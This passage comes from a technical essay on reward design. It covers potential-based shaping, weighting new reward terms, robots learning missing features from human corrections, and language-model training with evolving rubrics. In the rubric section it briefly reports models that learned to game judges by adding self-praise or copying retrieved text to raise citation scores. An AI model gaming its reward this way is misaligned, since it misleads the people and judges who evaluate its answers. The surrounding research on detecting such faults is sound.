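$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the new term doesn't change which policy is best.

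If episodes end, the final potential matters too. The chip-design system in *PhysEDA* (2026) starts every episode with an empty layout, so the starting potential is constant and the total correction depends only on the finished layout. The correction can therefore favour some layouts over others. A designer can prevent this by giving every final state a potential of zero.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The shaping term therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

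A coin term of this form would set the potential to 0.3 times the number of coins held. The forager would earn 0.297 for picking up a coin and lose 0.003 on each later step it held the coin. If it kept the coin forever, the discounted penalties would total exactly 0.297, canceling the pickup reward. Bailey's net-change term removes the incentive to juggle coins, but it has no such penalty, so the forager still gains reward by keeping them and coins remain a goal.

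This is also why a term meant to change the goal can't be potential-based. Suppose the designer gives every state with a polluted pond a potential of −1. The forager would lose 0.99 when it polluted the pond, then receive 0.01 at every step while the pond stayed polluted. These small rewards have a total discounted value of 0.99, which cancels the penalty. A lasting penalty needs a different form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition can change the best policy, which is what the pond penalty is meant to do.

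If a vitamin matters only because it leads to more offspring, potential-based shaping is a natural choice. It could help the forager learn sooner that vitamins lead to births, but it could not raise the vitamin's value above that of the discounted births, which was about 0.03 at pick-up in the earlier example.

The theorem also allows the potential to change over time, so a designer can introduce a training aid after learning has begun. The reward at each step must then include the new potential minus the potential as it stood before the step. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes attempts to convert any reward into this form. Later researchers showed that one popular conversion could alter the best policy, and proposed reducing the shaping coefficient to zero by the end of training instead. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents a way to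 convert curiosity rewards so that an agent can use them without changing its original goal.

### Setting the weight

The right coefficient for a new term depends on what the forager could earn from the other terms in its surroundings. Suppose it can spend its time either eating or collecting coins. If it eats $f$ units of food per second or collects $c$ coins per second, the two activities pay equally when

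$$\theta_{\text{coin}} = \theta_{\text{food}} \times \frac{f}{c}$$

With a larger coefficient, collecting coins gives more reward than eating. The table applies this to the coin supplies in Bailey's experiments, for 100 Ents that share the coins equally. The eating rate of 0.04 units per second is invented.

| Coins dropped per 10 seconds | Coins per Ent per second | Break-even coefficient |
|---|---|---|
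| 10 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 107 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A coefficient of 0.3 is well below the break-even point at the starting supply, but it makes coins more attractive than food once the supply passes 40 coins. A designer who tests a new term while the object is rare can therefore choose a weight that becomes dangerous when the object is common.

The forager usually has to choose between particular objects, and discounting favours the nearer one. Suppose one unit of food is two seconds away, so its present value is 0.3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.110. Collecting a coin half a second away would delay the meal by one second and reduce its value by 0.043, to 0.066. The coin's reward, discounted over half a second, is 0.78 times its coefficient. The forager should therefore go for the coin if the coin's coefficient is above 0.043 / 0.78, or about 0.06. This threshold is only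 a fifth of the food coefficient, so a small reward for a useless coin can make the forager delay a meal it needs to survive.

Both calculations compare only rewards and leave out the consequences for survival. A forager near starvation needs the next meal much more than a well-fed one does, but the food term gives both 0.3 per unit. Limiting the coin term would help. If the forager earned nothing for coins beyond the fifth, it could gain at most 1.5 from them.

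An automatic search could replace this arithmetic, as it did in Metoyer's study. Metoyer compared CMA-ES, which uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, with random search. Each method tried 120 combinations of weights and other settings, training each combination three times per task. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707, but fell to 0.587 when Metoyer trained it ten more times on each task. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower in this second round, probably because the search had picked candidates that were lucky in the first. The three random-search finalists improved, and the best of them scored 0.632, slightly ahead of the CMA-ES winner at 0.596. A system that adjusts coefficients after a few good results can also select a weight that scored well by luck, so it should confirm its choice on fresh experience. It should also adjust coefficients in small steps, because overly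 large steps drove RULE's coefficients to their limits.

### Learning after the reward has changed

Adding the term changes the reward immediately, but the forager's value function still reflects the old reward. If a vitamin now earns 0.5, a place one second away from it should gain about 0.30 in value. A simple learner that updates each estimate only from the next step's estimate must pass this gain back through the 50 steps in between, which can take 50 visits. Methods that update from several steps ahead are faster. The same delay applies when the designer removes a term.

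Some learners store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Every stored reward is out of date once the function changes, so the system should recalculate it by adding the new term:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \theta_{\text{new}}\,\phi_{\text{new}}$$

This works only if the stored observations contain enough information to calculate the feature. A record of the number of vitamins held before and after each step is enough for a net-change term, but a blurred camera image may not be. If a store of 100,000 steps contains only three encounters with vitamins, the new term will be zero in almost all of it, so the learner may need to sample those three more often. The Ents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as do the agents of Metoyer and of Wang and colleagues. PPO discards experience after a few updates, so it has no old rewards to correct, but it must gather new experience before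 the new term has any effect.

Rescaling causes another problem. Many learners divide each reward by the recent standard deviation of rewards to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Suppose the standard deviation was 0.1, so that a meal worth 0.3 counted as 3. If a large new term raises the standard deviation to 0.5, the same meal counts as 0.6. The ratios between rewards are unchanged, but the old value estimates for food are now five times too high. The system can avoid this by multiplying those estimates by 0.2 when the scale changes. Other learners clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a vitamin with a coefficient of 2 earns no more reward than one offspring does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that put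 further conditions on guarantees such as the shaping theorem. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner.

Making the agent temporarily more exploratory can speed up adaptation. De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) describe a system called MORPHIN in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*. It detects signs that the reward function has changed, then adjusts how quickly the agent learns and how much it explores, without retraining it from scratch. A system that adds its own reward terms could make these adjustments immediately, because it would not need to detect the change. *Efficient Language-Instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* describes a method that also keeps adapting an existing policy as a language model revises the reward. This approach suits the forager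 better than Wang and colleagues' procedure, which discards the trained policy after every revision.

Successor features deal with new coefficients more directly. Instead of learning only how much reward will follow an action, the agent learns how much of each feature will follow it. For action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates the discounted total of every feature under its current policy, $\psi(s,a)$, and multiplies these totals by the coefficients:

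$$Q(s,a) = \theta_1\,\psi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_K\,\psi_K(s,a)$$

Suppose the left path leads to 2 units of food and 1 coin, and the right path to 1 unit of food and 4 coins, after discounting. With both coefficients at 0.3, the left path is worth 0.9 and the right path 1.5. If the coin coefficient drops to 0.03, the values become 0.63 and 0.42, and the forager can switch to the left path without new learning. The predicted amounts of food and coins assume that the forager keeps following its old policy after the first choice, so it may still need practice to find the best behaviour under the new coefficients.

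The forager has no such prediction for a new feature. It may know how much food and how many coins lie along each path, but it has never estimated the number of vitamins. It has to learn $\psi_{K+1}$ from experience, much as it would learn a new value function, but it can still use its predictions for the other features. A dormant term avoids this delay if the forager has already encountered the object and tracks the feature before its coefficient matters.

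## Learning a missing term from a person's corrections

The methods so far need somebody to describe the new feature in words or code. A person can also show a robot what is missing. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table on a path over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot's reward function has terms for the cup's height above the table and its tilt, but none for laptops, so none of them accounts for the push.

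The surprising event here is the person's behaviour. The robot may have predicted its own path over the laptop perfectly, in which case a detector based on world-model errors would have detected nothing unusual.

### Checking whether a known feature explains the push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a test for such pushes. It assumes that people don't waste much effort, so someone who wants the cup lower will push it more or less straight down. The robot measures how the push changed its known features, then calculates the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its confidence that the known features explain the push is

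$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest equivalent one, $k$ is the number of directions in which a push can act (seven for an arm with seven joints), and $\lambda$ measures how much people dislike effort. Confidence falls as the known features leave more of the effort unexplained.

Suppose $\lambda$ and the confidence threshold are both 1. A person pushes the arm down with a squared effort of 10, and the most efficient push for the same change in height would have taken 9.5. The confidence is 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7, so the robot changes its coefficient for height. Another person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, also with a squared effort of 10. The arm sinks slightly, but a squared effort of 0.5 would have been enough for that. The confidence is 7 / (2 × 9.5), or about 0.37, which is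 below the threshold.

In the 2020 study, the robot learned less from pushes that its known features were less likely to explain. Twelve people corrected a real robot arm, sometimes for a feature the robot had and sometimes for one it lacked. When the robot lacked the feature, its final behaviour was significantly closer to the target than when it learned from every push at full strength. The two methods did equally well when the robot had the feature. Discounting a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the missing feature, so it would still carry the next cup over the laptop.

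### From a push to a new term

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use the same low confidence as a trigger for adding a term. Their method, FERL, works like this:

1. When a person pushes the arm, estimate the confidence.
2. If it is above the threshold, adjust the existing coefficients and continue.
3. If it is below the threshold, ask the person for several feature traces. A feature trace is a movement from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable.
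4. Train a small neural network on the traces. Its input is the robot's raw state, such as the positions of its joints and of the objects, and its output is the strength of the feature.
5. Add the network to the reward function as a new feature, with a coefficient of zero.
6. Return to the original push, use it to set the coefficient, and plan a new path.

The person usually doesn't have to put a number on the feature, because the traces only need to show the order of the states, from strong to weak. For a more complex feature, such as one that covers the space between two objects, the person also rates its strength at the start and end of some traces. For two states $s$ and $s'$, the network's outputs $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(s')$ give the probability that the feature is stronger in the first:

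$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; w\sum_{\text{equal}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

The first sum covers every pair of states within a trace, with the earlier state first, and is small when the feature's value decreases along the trace. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces. It is smallest when the feature has the same value in both states of each pair, so that all traces start equally high and end equally low. The weight $w$ balances the two sums.

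For example, a trace with three states, at 0, 15 and 30 centimetres from the laptop, contains three ordered pairs. If the untrained network gives every state the same value, each probability is one half and the loss is 3 × 0.693 = 2.08. If the network learns the values 1, 0.5 and 0, the loss falls to 0.47 + 0.47 + 0.31 = 1.26. If those values were reversed, the loss would be 3.26.

A few traces provide a lot of training data because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a trace's length. A trace of 40 states has 780 ordered pairs, so ten such traces have 7,800. The ten traces give only 90 pairs of two starting states or two final states, so Bobu and colleagues repeat each of these pairs five times and give it ten times the weight.

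The traces define the feature, but they don't determine whether it is good or bad. That comes from the original push. Bobu and colleagues write the update for costs, and for rewards it becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{original path})]$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature's total along a path and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the laptop feature adds up to 12 on the original path and 4 on the corrected one. With a step size of 0.05, the coefficient moves from 0 to 0.05 × (4 − 12) = −0.4, a penalty for being near the laptop. If the person had pulled the arm towards the laptop, the coefficient would have been positive. FERL therefore needs no separate theory of what is worth rewarding. Inverse reward design can only leave the value of something new uncertain, whereas here a person supplies the missing evidence.

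The size of the coefficient is less certain than its sign. The size depends on how far the person pushed the arm and on a step size that a designer chose, so finding the right balance with the other terms may take several more pushes.

### Tests with experts and other users

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL on a JACO robot arm with seven joints, using traces from someone who knew the algorithm. They taught it six features, including distance from the table, distance from a laptop, and a personal-space rule that kept the arm three times as far from a person's front as from their side. They compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues report in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) that distance from the table and from the laptop needed only four traces. A feature that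 penalised passing over or between two objects needed more, and the network learned only its general shape.

When the network received both positions and orientations, it often learned accidental correlations between them, so the main results come from networks that received only one or the other. An automatic method for choosing which input to use was right about 85% of the time.

To test the full reward function, the researchers set up three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward from complete demonstrations of the task, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It also had access to the two known features, and its demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces did. FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than the baseline's in all three tasks, regardless of the amount of data. This is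 probably because demonstrations have to convey both what matters and how much it matters, while traces only have to convey what matters.

Twelve other people then taught three of the features, giving ten traces each per feature. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant. Rewards built from the users' features also outperformed the baseline, even though the baseline used expert demonstrations from the physical arm.

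This is good evidence that people can teach a feature once they know which one to teach, but weaker evidence for the whole procedure. All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can identify and teach whatever made them push the arm. An expert also provided the pushes that set the coefficients. In the 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues had people teach every feature from scratch, and the advantage over the baseline was less clear when novices taught the features.

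### A missing feature or a misplaced one

Suppose the robot has learned to avoid the laptop, and someone then moves the laptop. If the learned feature still responds to the old position, the person has to push the arm again, and no known feature explains the push. FERL would ask for new traces and add a second laptop feature. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a robot could keep adding features like this, and that the extra ones could later lead it to learn the wrong thing.

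Their remedy is a second test before the request for traces:

1. Measure how far the object has moved.
2. Shift the original and corrected paths by the same distance, so that they pass the object's old position.
3. Recalculate the confidence for each known feature on the shifted paths.
4. If a feature now explains the push, move that feature to the object's new position. If none does, ask the person to teach a new one.

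They demonstrated this on a simulated arm with a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both learned features were zero on the original and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push. On the shifted paths, the push lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot therefore moved its laptop feature instead of learning a new one.

The test works best when the robot knows which object moved. Otherwise the robot must try each possibility in turn. The test also assumes that each push concerns a single feature. Lourenço and colleagues showed it working in one simulated set-up without a user study, so it isn't clear how often the test would confuse a misplaced feature with a missing one. The test can also handle a new object that people treat like a familiar one. A robot that encounters a mobile phone for the first time could try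 a copy of the laptop feature and see whether anyone corrects it.

Spoken or written corrections allow a wider range of repairs. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The paper compares FLEX with a method that could only add features, using small navigation tasks scored from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best path). Both scored 1.00 when the task required only an addition. When it required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other method 0.69.

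In longer sequences with a simulated arm, the add-only method got worse as corrections accumulated, because it collected irrelevant features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX higher for performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unintended consequences. FLEX uses language only to choose features and learns their coefficients from demonstrations, so the correction "Stay even further away from the laptop" would not increase the penalty. The language model also fills gaps with common sense, which the researchers acknowledge fails for unusual personal preferences.

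### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a nearby cup, lengthen its path and change its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual scene until that motion is acceptable. Since the motion hasn't changed, only the moved object can explain the correction.

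Their system, FERRET, learns from these edits much as FERL learns from movements of the arm. One version describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the hand right. Two other versions use a network that can also represent relations between objects.

In the most informative test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. When the traces were made by moving the robot, every method, including FERL, learned to avoid the area around both objects. When only the laptop was moved, the version based on relative positions learned a feature close to the correct one. The two network versions marked too large an area, and FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

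Another test required the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL's input doesn't record whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The two network versions of FERRET had almost no error with the closed cup. But someone had already given FERRET a list of attributes such as "open", "fragile" and "hot". Without the relevant attribute on that list, FERRET would have the same problem as FERL. Ngui and colleagues also made all the traces themselves, so we don't know whether other people would find this kind of correction natural.

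### Robots that name what they are unsure of

FERL relies on a person to notice a problem, but a robot can also look for gaps in what people have already shown it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on the observation that people keep a quantity steady when they pay attention to it. If the cup stays upright in all ten demonstrations but passes the laptop at distances from 5 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably attending to the tilt and not to the laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to show it, so it names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

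Twelve people tested this with a Franka robot arm. Each demonstrated the task after three kinds of request, and the researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward.

| Request | Change in reward score | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot first shows its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

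Only naming the feature improved the reward on average. The differences in workload and preference were not statistically significant. Much of the improvement came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations, because after naming a feature it could assume that the person had concentrated on it. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences in reward were no longer significant. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the value of a good question but not the robot's ability to find one.

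Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features. So does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same kind of detection to guide questions about people's preferences. Neither method can add a feature that is missing from the list, so they are better suited to setting the weights of dormant terms.

In one result that bears on FERL, participants who watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task. People who can see that a robot is doing something wrong may therefore not know which feature it has failed to learn.

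### Missed and mistaken corrections

A person can correct only what they notice. Someone beside the table can see coffee passing over a laptop, but they may not notice a slow poison or pollution in a distant pond. Physical corrections also require access to the robot, and nobody can push an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks. The person must also be able to demonstrate the feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that comfort, for example, may be too abstract to teach by moving the robot's arm. Finally, the robot's input must contain the relevant information. Someone who knew about the polluted pond could guide the forager from dirty water to clean, but the forager could not learn about pollution from those traces if its sensors registered no difference.

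A robot can also overlook a missing feature when a known one happens to fit the person's behavior. In the 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to stay clear of a laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop mattered, so a robot using FERL would not have asked for traces.

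The opposite mistake occurs when someone demonstrates a known feature awkwardly. The same study asked people to keep the cup close to the table. Under the robot's feature, the best movement was to lower the cup at once and then slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, and a single demonstration often left the robot unsure what they wanted. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell whether low confidence comes from a missing feature or from a wrong assumption about how people behave.

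The confidence formula also adds a bias, because it measures wasted effort in absolute terms. With the earlier settings, suppose a strong push has a squared effort of 100 and the most efficient equivalent would have taken 85. The push is fairly efficient, but the confidence is only 7 / 30, or 0.23, so the robot asks for a new feature. A gentle push away from the laptop, with a squared effort of 1 and no change in any known feature, gets a confidence of 7 / 2 = 3.5, so the robot treats it as explained and learns nothing from it.

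Waiting for several corrections would reduce both kinds of error. When Bobu and colleagues combined all twelve demonstrations of staying close to the table, the robot identified the right feature. But the person would have to correct the same fault repeatedly, and each time the coffee would be over the laptop.

An easier safeguard would be to let the person decline to teach a feature. Someone who had only pushed clumsily could tell the robot that nothing was missing, and the false alarm would take a few seconds instead of adding a term. FERL as published doesn't offer this option. It always asks for the traces and adds a feature once the confidence falls below the threshold.

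## Adding criteria while a language model is being trained

A language model produces too many answers during training for a person to read them all. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, sampled more than 85,000 scripts in a single round of training a small model to write for three types of video. In this system and several others, language models look through the answers and write new reward terms while training continues.

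### Rubrics as reward functions

A question such as "How should I store my insulin?" has many good answers, and a program can't check them against a key. Developers often use a rubric instead. This is a list of written criteria, and a judge model (another language model) scores each answer against every criterion. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, calculate the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

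$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(c_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $J$ is the judge's score, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The divisor is the highest total an answer can reach, so a perfect answer scores 1. Criteria with negative weights describe faults.

Suppose the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. An answer earns 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky and 3 for explaining why, and loses 4 for irrelevant detail. If it mentions the limewater, gets half credit for the explanation and includes irrelevant detail, it scores (9 + 1.5 − 4) / 12, or about 0.54.

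Apart from the division, this is the same kind of sum as the forager's reward. The judge's score is the feature and the weight is the coefficient, so each new criterion adds a reward term. Features are far easier to write here because any sentence the judge can apply will serve as one, whereas the forager's designer had to choose a sensor and define what counts as a pick-up.

The systems in this section all train with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer is one rollout. GRPO then compares each answer's reward $S_i$ with the rest of the group:

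$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{standard deviation}(S)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If a criterion gives every answer in a group the same score, it shifts the mean by the same amount as each $S_i$, so subtracting the mean cancels its effect. A criterion therefore affects training only when its scores differ within a group.

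### Why fixed criteria wear out

A rubric can be too hard at the start of training and too easy by the end. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak model's answers may all get low scores, while an improved model's answers increasingly satisfy every criterion. Either way, the rewards hardly differ within a group of answers.

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a model that alternates on a fixed schedule between learning to answer questions and learning to write criteria. At checkpoints up to step 800, every answer received the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups, and in 44% by step 1,000. The loss of useful rewards can thus continue even while the criterion writer is still learning.

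Criteria also become inadequate when the model develops faults that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two answers to the carbon dioxide question. Both mention the limewater, but one adds the useful point that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both earn all 9 points because the only criterion is mentioning the limewater.

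Models that praise their own answers are a worse case. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to include sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to score the advice as relevant. A chemistry rubric is unlikely to contain a criterion against self-praise.

### Comparing answers in pairs

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, looks for such gaps at every training step:

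1. For each question, sample eight answers from the current model and eight from a comparison model. The comparison model is either the untrained starting model or the model from the previous step.
2. Pair the answers. For each pair, a language model (o3-mini) lists differences that the existing rubric does not cover and turns the important ones into new criteria with positive weights.
3. Merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
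4. Add them to the rubric that people wrote, score the answers and update the model.
5. At the next step, start again from the human-written rubric.

This procedure adds a criterion when two answers differ in a way that no existing criterion scores and o3-mini judges that the difference matters. It has no numerical threshold of surprise, and o3-mini can return an empty list. Because the weights are positive, each criterion about a fault has to describe it as something to avoid, as in "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

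Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with several kinds of rubric. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
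| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus new criteria from pairs (starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus new criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs worked better than examining answers one at a time. The gain on AlpacaEval reached 8.6 points, but only 2.4 to 3.5 after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of the test's 198 questions.

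Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The error in the direction of a training update then satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{k\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where each $g$ is the update that one of the two rewards would produce and $C$ depends on the model. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this upper limit. But the argument assumes that the new criterion belongs on the true list. A mistaken criterion would introduce an error of its own, which the formula leaves out.

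### A pool that grows and shrinks

OnlineRubrics throws its new criteria away after one step. Shao and colleagues keep the useful ones in a method called reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics (RLER). They used it to train DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. RLER works like this:

1. Before training, search the web for each question and have GPT-4.1 write criteria based on the results. These persistent criteria apply throughout training.
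2. At each step, sample a group of answers to the question, including the searches behind them.
3. Give GPT-4.1 the question, the answers, the search results and the current criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths that the rubric doesn't yet reward, and negative criteria for faults. One such fault is copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.
4. Score the answers on all the criteria, old and new, and update the model.
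5. Look at the scores on each criterion added during training. Remove any with zero variance, meaning that every answer got the same score. Of the rest, keep only a fixed number with the largest standard deviations.

The persistent criteria are anchor terms, like the pain term in Bailey's simulation, because the last step never removes them. Without that step, the number of criteria would keep growing, and so would the work of judging them.

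Shao and colleagues demonstrated the negative criteria in a small experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (having a language model look up documents before it answers). The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which the initial rubric did not discourage. RLER added a criterion that penalised answering in code, and code became less common as training continued. This is a clear example of an automatic system detecting an unforeseen behaviour and adding a reward term for it, but an experiment on one request can't show how often that would happen.

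In larger experiments, leaving out the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This is a modest share of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The persistent criteria are useful by themselves, partly because they draw on searches. In a separate test with fixed rubrics, search-based criteria led to an average of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria a model wrote from memory.

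To test whether DR Tulu improved mainly by learning the opinions of a stronger model, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built DR Tulu, both as the judge and as the writer of new criteria. After 1,000 training steps, the average score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. A model can therefore learn a good deal from rewards that its own starting version helps to produce. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the new criteria, because the reward also included the persistent ones.

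### What the variance filter throws away

Suppose a model has written four answers to the question about insulin, and the rubric contains these criteria:

| Criterion | Scores of the four answers | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends refrigerating unopened insulin (positive) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Dropped |
| Gives storage times for different types of insulin (positive) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Kept |
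| Says that insulin can be frozen (negative) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Dropped |

The first criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on GRPO training. If the second were the only criterion, the values of $A_i$ would be −1, +1, −1 and +1, and training would favour the second and fourth answers.

The third criterion shows a risk of removing criteria that have zero variance. It penalizes answers that recommend freezing insulin. Freezing damages insulin, so this advice could harm someone. None of the four answers makes this mistake, so the criterion has zero variance and removing it doesn't affect the current update. But if the model later starts to make the mistake, it won't be penalized unless the criterion writer notices the problem again.

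That could take a long time if the fault is rare. If one answer in 1,000 recommends freezing, only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers would contain that advice. In the other 99.2%, the filter would delete a criterion against it. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit rule. It allows a criterion to be retired once every answer avoids the error it penalises, "to make room for new distinctions".

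The size cap also works against criteria for rare faults. When scores are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is highest when half the answers meet the criterion, at 0.5. It is 0.33 when one answer in eight has a fault. A style criterion that divides the answers evenly can therefore displace one about a rare but dangerous mistake. RLER's instructions for writing criteria don't require judging how serious a fault is, so seriousness does not affect which criteria stay.

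A designer can make a criterion against a known harm persistent, which protects it from deletion. Such a criterion resembles a dormant term, except that it has its full weight from the start. Under RLER, a criterion against a harm that only the criterion writer discovered has no such protection. One remedy would be to put criteria through probation and retirement before deleting them.

The filter also removes a criterion that every answer fails. If all four answers were written in Python, the negative criterion would score 1 for each, and the filter would drop it. GRPO couldn't have used the criterion then anyway, since none of the answers was better than the others on it. But it would have become useful as soon as one answer contained no code.

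### Replacing only what every answer satisfies

In RARE, Tian and colleagues use a narrower rule. The model writes eight scripts for each request, and a criterion can be replaced only if all eight get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements that the remaining criteria don't cover. The judge scores the same scripts again on the new criteria before the model learns from them. The rest of the rubric stays the same. Criteria on which every script does badly are kept because they may indicate something the model still has to learn.

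In one example, eight scripts involving a ghost all contained everything the request had asked for, so GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion that checked for this with one about cause and effect. One script explained its earlier clues and kept full marks. Another scored zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement. The positive kind rewards a desirable quality, the negative kind gives full marks when a particular flaw is absent, and the mixed kind allows both. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct four times with each method and tested it on 596 requests, using twelve quality measures that did not change with the rubrics.

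| Training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| RARE, positive replacements | 73.96 |
| RARE, mixed replacements | 74.63 |
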